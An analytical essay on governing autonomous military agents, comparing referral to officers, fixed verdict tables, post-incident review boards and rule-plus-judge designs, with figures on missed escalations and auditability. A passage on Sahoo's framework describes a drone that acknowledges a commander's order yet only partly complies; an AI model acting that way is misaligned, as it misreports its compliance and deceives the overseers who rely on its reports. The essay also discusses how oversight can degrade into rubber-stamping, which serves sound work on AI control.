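Three-quarters of the cases the officers see are harmless, so approving becomes a habit. If they approve everything, all 200 escalatory manoeuvres go ahead. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, so a high rate alone can't distinguish the two. They recommend counting rejections and recording the reasons for them. A navy could also mix known escalatory cases into the queue to see whether officers still catch them. Sahoo proposes similar hidden tests for the agents, using small corrections that look like ordinary commands.

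The fleet would make better use of the officers' time if it used both the rule and the judge and referred only their disagreements. The boats would carry out manoeuvres that both allowed and drop those that both blocked. The officers would then decide 46 escalatory and 578 harmless cases, which would take about 21 hours. If they were as accurate as the judge and errors were again independent, the fleet would miss about four escalations and block about 11 harmless manoeuvres. If the officers approved everything, the fleet would miss 48 escalations instead of 200.

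*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) raises two problems that these figures leave out. Davidovic argues that when a language model runs an agent, even coded instructions about when to ask a human depend on how the model interprets them. Engineers can avoid this by putting the referral rule in a separate program, and Davidovic recommends controls that no language model interprets.

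Her other objection, that the officer may see only the information an agent selected, is harder to answer. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police withheld a video that gave him an alibi. The prosecutor made the decision, but the missing video explains the mistake. Davidovic concludes that a final human sign-off in such cases is "little more than window-dressing". Her argument concerns agents that combine data from many sensors, so it applies less to an officer who can look at a plain radar track. But raw data takes longer to read, and at ten minutes per case the 650 referrals would take 108 hours.

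### Verdicts fixed before deployment

The verdict table is a small, fixed version of the micro-directives that Casey and Niblett predicted in *The Death of Rules and Standards*. Their *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* explains the idea with road signs. A yield sign is a standard and a stop sign is a crude rule. A smart traffic light is an early micro-directive, because software turns traffic data into a simple command for each driver, who sees red or green and never has to read the list of conditions behind it. *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Schneier on Security, 2023) gives another existing example, the takedown notice under American copyright law.

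For this to work, lawmakers have to state the law's goal exactly. Casey and Niblett point out that an algorithm told only to minimise car accidents would set the speed limit at zero. Similarly, a judge told only to minimise escalation would keep every boat in port. The navy would have to state how many patrols it would give up to prevent one clash, which a vague order lets everyone avoid doing.

Lawmakers can avoid setting a goal by training the algorithm to copy judges' past decisions. For the boats, it would copy officers' verdicts. Casey and Niblett warn that the algorithm copies any bias the judges share, and that if it replaces them, there may be no new decisions to update the law. It also needs many past cases, so they consider it unsuitable for areas of law that rarely reach court. Navies have few past cases too.

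They also ask what the algorithm should do if it predicts that 60 per cent of judges would hold a defendant liable. Holding him liable every time would treat a close question as settled. A verdict table that stored only the majority's answer would likewise hide disagreement among the officers. Reviewers could fix this by marking the rows where officers were closely split, so that those cases are referred to a person.

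If the table copies the judge exactly, it starts with the judge's 10 missed escalations and 98 false blocks. Officers can then correct bad verdicts before a boat acts on them, which none of the other designs allows. But the number of rows doubles with each yes-or-no fact added to the table.

| Yes-or-no facts | Rows | Officer time at two minutes per row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 hours |
| 20 | About 1 million | 35,000 hours, or 19 years' work for one person |
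| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 36 million hours, or 20,000 years' work |

A large navy could supply 19 years of staff time, but it is much less likely that its officers would still be reading carefully after ten thousand rows each.

Software can do part of the review. In a table with 20 facts, about 10.5 million pairs of rows differ in just one fact. A program can compare every pair and list those in which removing a sign of danger, such as an active fire-control radar, changes the verdict from "allow" to "block". This would find inconsistent verdicts, but not a mistake that the judge makes consistently or a fact missing from the table.

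### Rulings that become rules

Under the later-review design, the boats follow the distance rule at sea. After an incident, a board decides whether the conduct was provocative and adds a clause to cover similar cases. This applies the method of the common law, in which courts decide the case first and work out the principle afterwards, which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes considered a merit.

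The board's work comes too late to affect the first 10,000 manoeuvres, which still produce 40 missed escalations and 490 false blocks. The rule should improve after that, but the board may write bad clauses.

Schauer argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that Holmes's view underestimates how much a single case can distort a rule. A new rule will govern many cases, but the judge who makes it sees only one and tends to assume it is typical. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. Schauer's example is a person who buys more insurance because there was a hurricane last week, although that hurricane doesn't help predict the next ten years. In the same issue of the law review, Sherwin describes a related error, anchoring, in which people start from a particular fact and adjust too little. After a clash at 700 metres, a board might set the new limit at 750 because it started from 700.

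A board that reviews only incidents also never sees the harmless manoeuvres that its rulings will block. Suppose each new clause would catch four of the 40 missed escalations and block another 98 harmless manoeuvres, 1 per cent of the total. If the clauses don't overlap, ten of them would catch all 40 escalations but triple the number of harmless manoeuvres blocked, from 490 to 1,470. The board would still see each clause as a clear success. To see the harmless manoeuvres a clause would block, the board would have to test it against the log of ordinary patrols before adopting it.

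Sahoo's framework includes a review of this kind, and its worked scenario shows how easily one case can produce a rule. Eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an adversary feeds them false sensor data about a target. The commander tells them to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target. The review afterwards calls for a stricter certification threshold for every drone of that class. The threshold may well have been too lax, but one drone's behaviour on one mission is little evidence about the whole class.

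Whoever sets a standard can forbid others to turn it into rules. In one case discussed in *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014), a Florida court had listed the evidence police needed before they could rely on a drug-sniffing dog to justify a search. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the checklist and told courts to consider all the circumstances. Coenen found that such bans reduce the errors that rigid rules cause, but stop lower courts from experimenting and the Supreme Court from learning from the results. A navy could get some of the benefit of both approaches by trying a new clause in one squadron for a fixed period before applying it to the whole fleet.

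The board must also treat people fairly when it judges conduct the rule allowed. Law & Liberty reports that Montana once replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and that the state's supreme court struck the law down because drivers could not tell what it required. An engineer whose boat stayed 600 metres away, as the rule required, could make the same complaint if the board held her responsible for a provocation. The board could avoid this by changing the rule without punishing her.

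### Once an opponent knows the line

An opponent can also read the new clauses if the navy publishes them, and can work out many of them by watching the boats. Casey and Niblett note the same problem in tax law, where announcing a rule's exact content helps people evade its purpose.

*Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) analyses what people learn when a government does not enforce its own law. If the government ignores breaches of an exact rule, people learn fairly clearly what they can get away with. If the law is a standard, they can't be sure whether the government is too weak to act or does not regard their conduct as a breach, and this doubt may keep them compliant. Suppose a navy warns foreign ships to stay 500 metres from its boats, but the boats' escalation limit prevents them from responding. After a few approaches to 450 metres, the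 other side will know that the navy won't enforce the warning. A warning against "unsafe approaches" would take longer to test.

Sahoo suggests keeping thresholds secret and varying them at random within an approved range. Suppose each boat turns away from a warship at a random distance between 500 and 700 metres. An opponent couldn't predict the next distance, but after 19 encounters the shortest and longest distances he had seen would, on average, each be 10 metres from the ends of the range. He could then herd the boats by staying just inside 700 metres. Secrecy would also give up the advantage Schelling saw in limits that both sides can recognise.

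The add-only judge gives the navy some of both. The navy can publish the 500-metre rule and keep the judge secret, because the judge can only make the boats more cautious and so can't make them break the published rule, as an override judge could at any time.

Casey and Niblett describe another option, in which a government commits to a rule's exact content in advance but reveals it only after people have acted. A navy could do this by giving a neutral party a sealed copy of its verdict table before a patrol. After an incident, the navy could use cryptography to reveal the row that governed it and prove that the row came from the original table, without showing the rest. The other side could check that nobody had rewritten the limit afterwards, though each row it saw would help it a little in the next encounter.

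### How auditable each design is

The table shows how each design rates on the four parts of auditability, assuming that the navy freezes the judge and logs every input, including which part of the limit blocked a manoeuvre. Sarkar's software similarly logs which principle triggered each intervention.

| Design | Test before use | Replay a decision | Say what caused it | Let an outsider check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
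| Add-only judge | Good for the rule's cap, fair for the judge | Good | Good for the rule's blocks, poor for the judge's | Good for the published rule |
| Override judge | Fair, because every lifted block depends on the judge | Good | Poor when the judge lifts a block | Poor, because a boat inside 500 metres may have permission |
| Referral | Good for the rule, fair for the officers | Poor, because nobody can rerun an officer's decision | Fair, because she can give reasons but may misremember | Poor, because outsiders can't see an approval |
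| Verdict table | Good if officers can review every row, otherwise fair | Good | Good for finding the row, poor for explaining its verdict | Fair with a sealed copy |
| Later review | Good for the current rule, poor for future rulings | Good for the boat, poor for the board | Good if the board publishes its reasons | Good for published rules |

The override judge has the fewest false blocks in the example, so frustrated operators would probably like it best. It is also the hardest to defend after a clash, because the log would show that the rule had blocked the manoeuvre and a model had lifted the block, and nobody could establish why.

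### Proposals for governing agents in 2026

Several proposals published in 2026 combine rules and judgment in similar ways, but not all of them concern the military. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* covers agents in businesses, and *SARC* covers AI agents in general. Blycha and colleagues apply their legal interlock to a mission plan for a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

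| Proposal | How it combines rules and judgment | Closest designs |
|---|---|---|
| *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* | Hard rules block an action or refer it to a person; soft rules produce warnings that a language model can weigh with the context | Add-only judge, referral |
| *SARC* | Hard constraints block; escalation constraints suspend an action until somebody rules on it; soft constraints log it or slow it down | Referral |
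| Blycha and colleagues | Four clauses run on hardware inside the drone, and two more check its records after it reconnects | Add-only judge, later review |
| Sahoo | Agents pause when they have used up a budget of irreversible actions; reviews after incidents update the framework | Referral, later review |

In all four, a hard limit holds whatever a model outputs, so none of them resembles the override judge. *SARC* usefully adds that software should always check a hard constraint before the action if it can. Its escalation constraints compare a value with a threshold, so no language model has to interpret them, which is what Davidovic wanted.

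Sahoo's budget addresses a weakness of limits on single actions, which can allow many small steps that add up to a large one. Each action gets a score from 0, for a fully reversible action, to 1, for something like authorising a weapon release. The agent adds up its scores and must ask a person for permission to continue when the total reaches a figure set by the commander. In the river scenario, each of the eight drones has a budget of 5, but the group has a joint budget of 25, so they cannot all use their full budgets.

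The budget conflicts with another part of the framework. Sahoo also gives the agents a control score, which is the lowest of six measures, and allows them only reversible actions when the score falls below 0.6. One measure is the share of the budget that remains. A drone with a budget of 5 therefore can no longer take irreversible actions once it has spent more than 2, and would never reach the point of asking for more budget. Sahoo probably did not intend this, because the budget warning comes only when less than 30 per cent remains. Each safeguard is reasonable alone, as were the two that interfered with each other on the stock exchanges in August 2015. Leaving the budget out of the control score would fix the problem.
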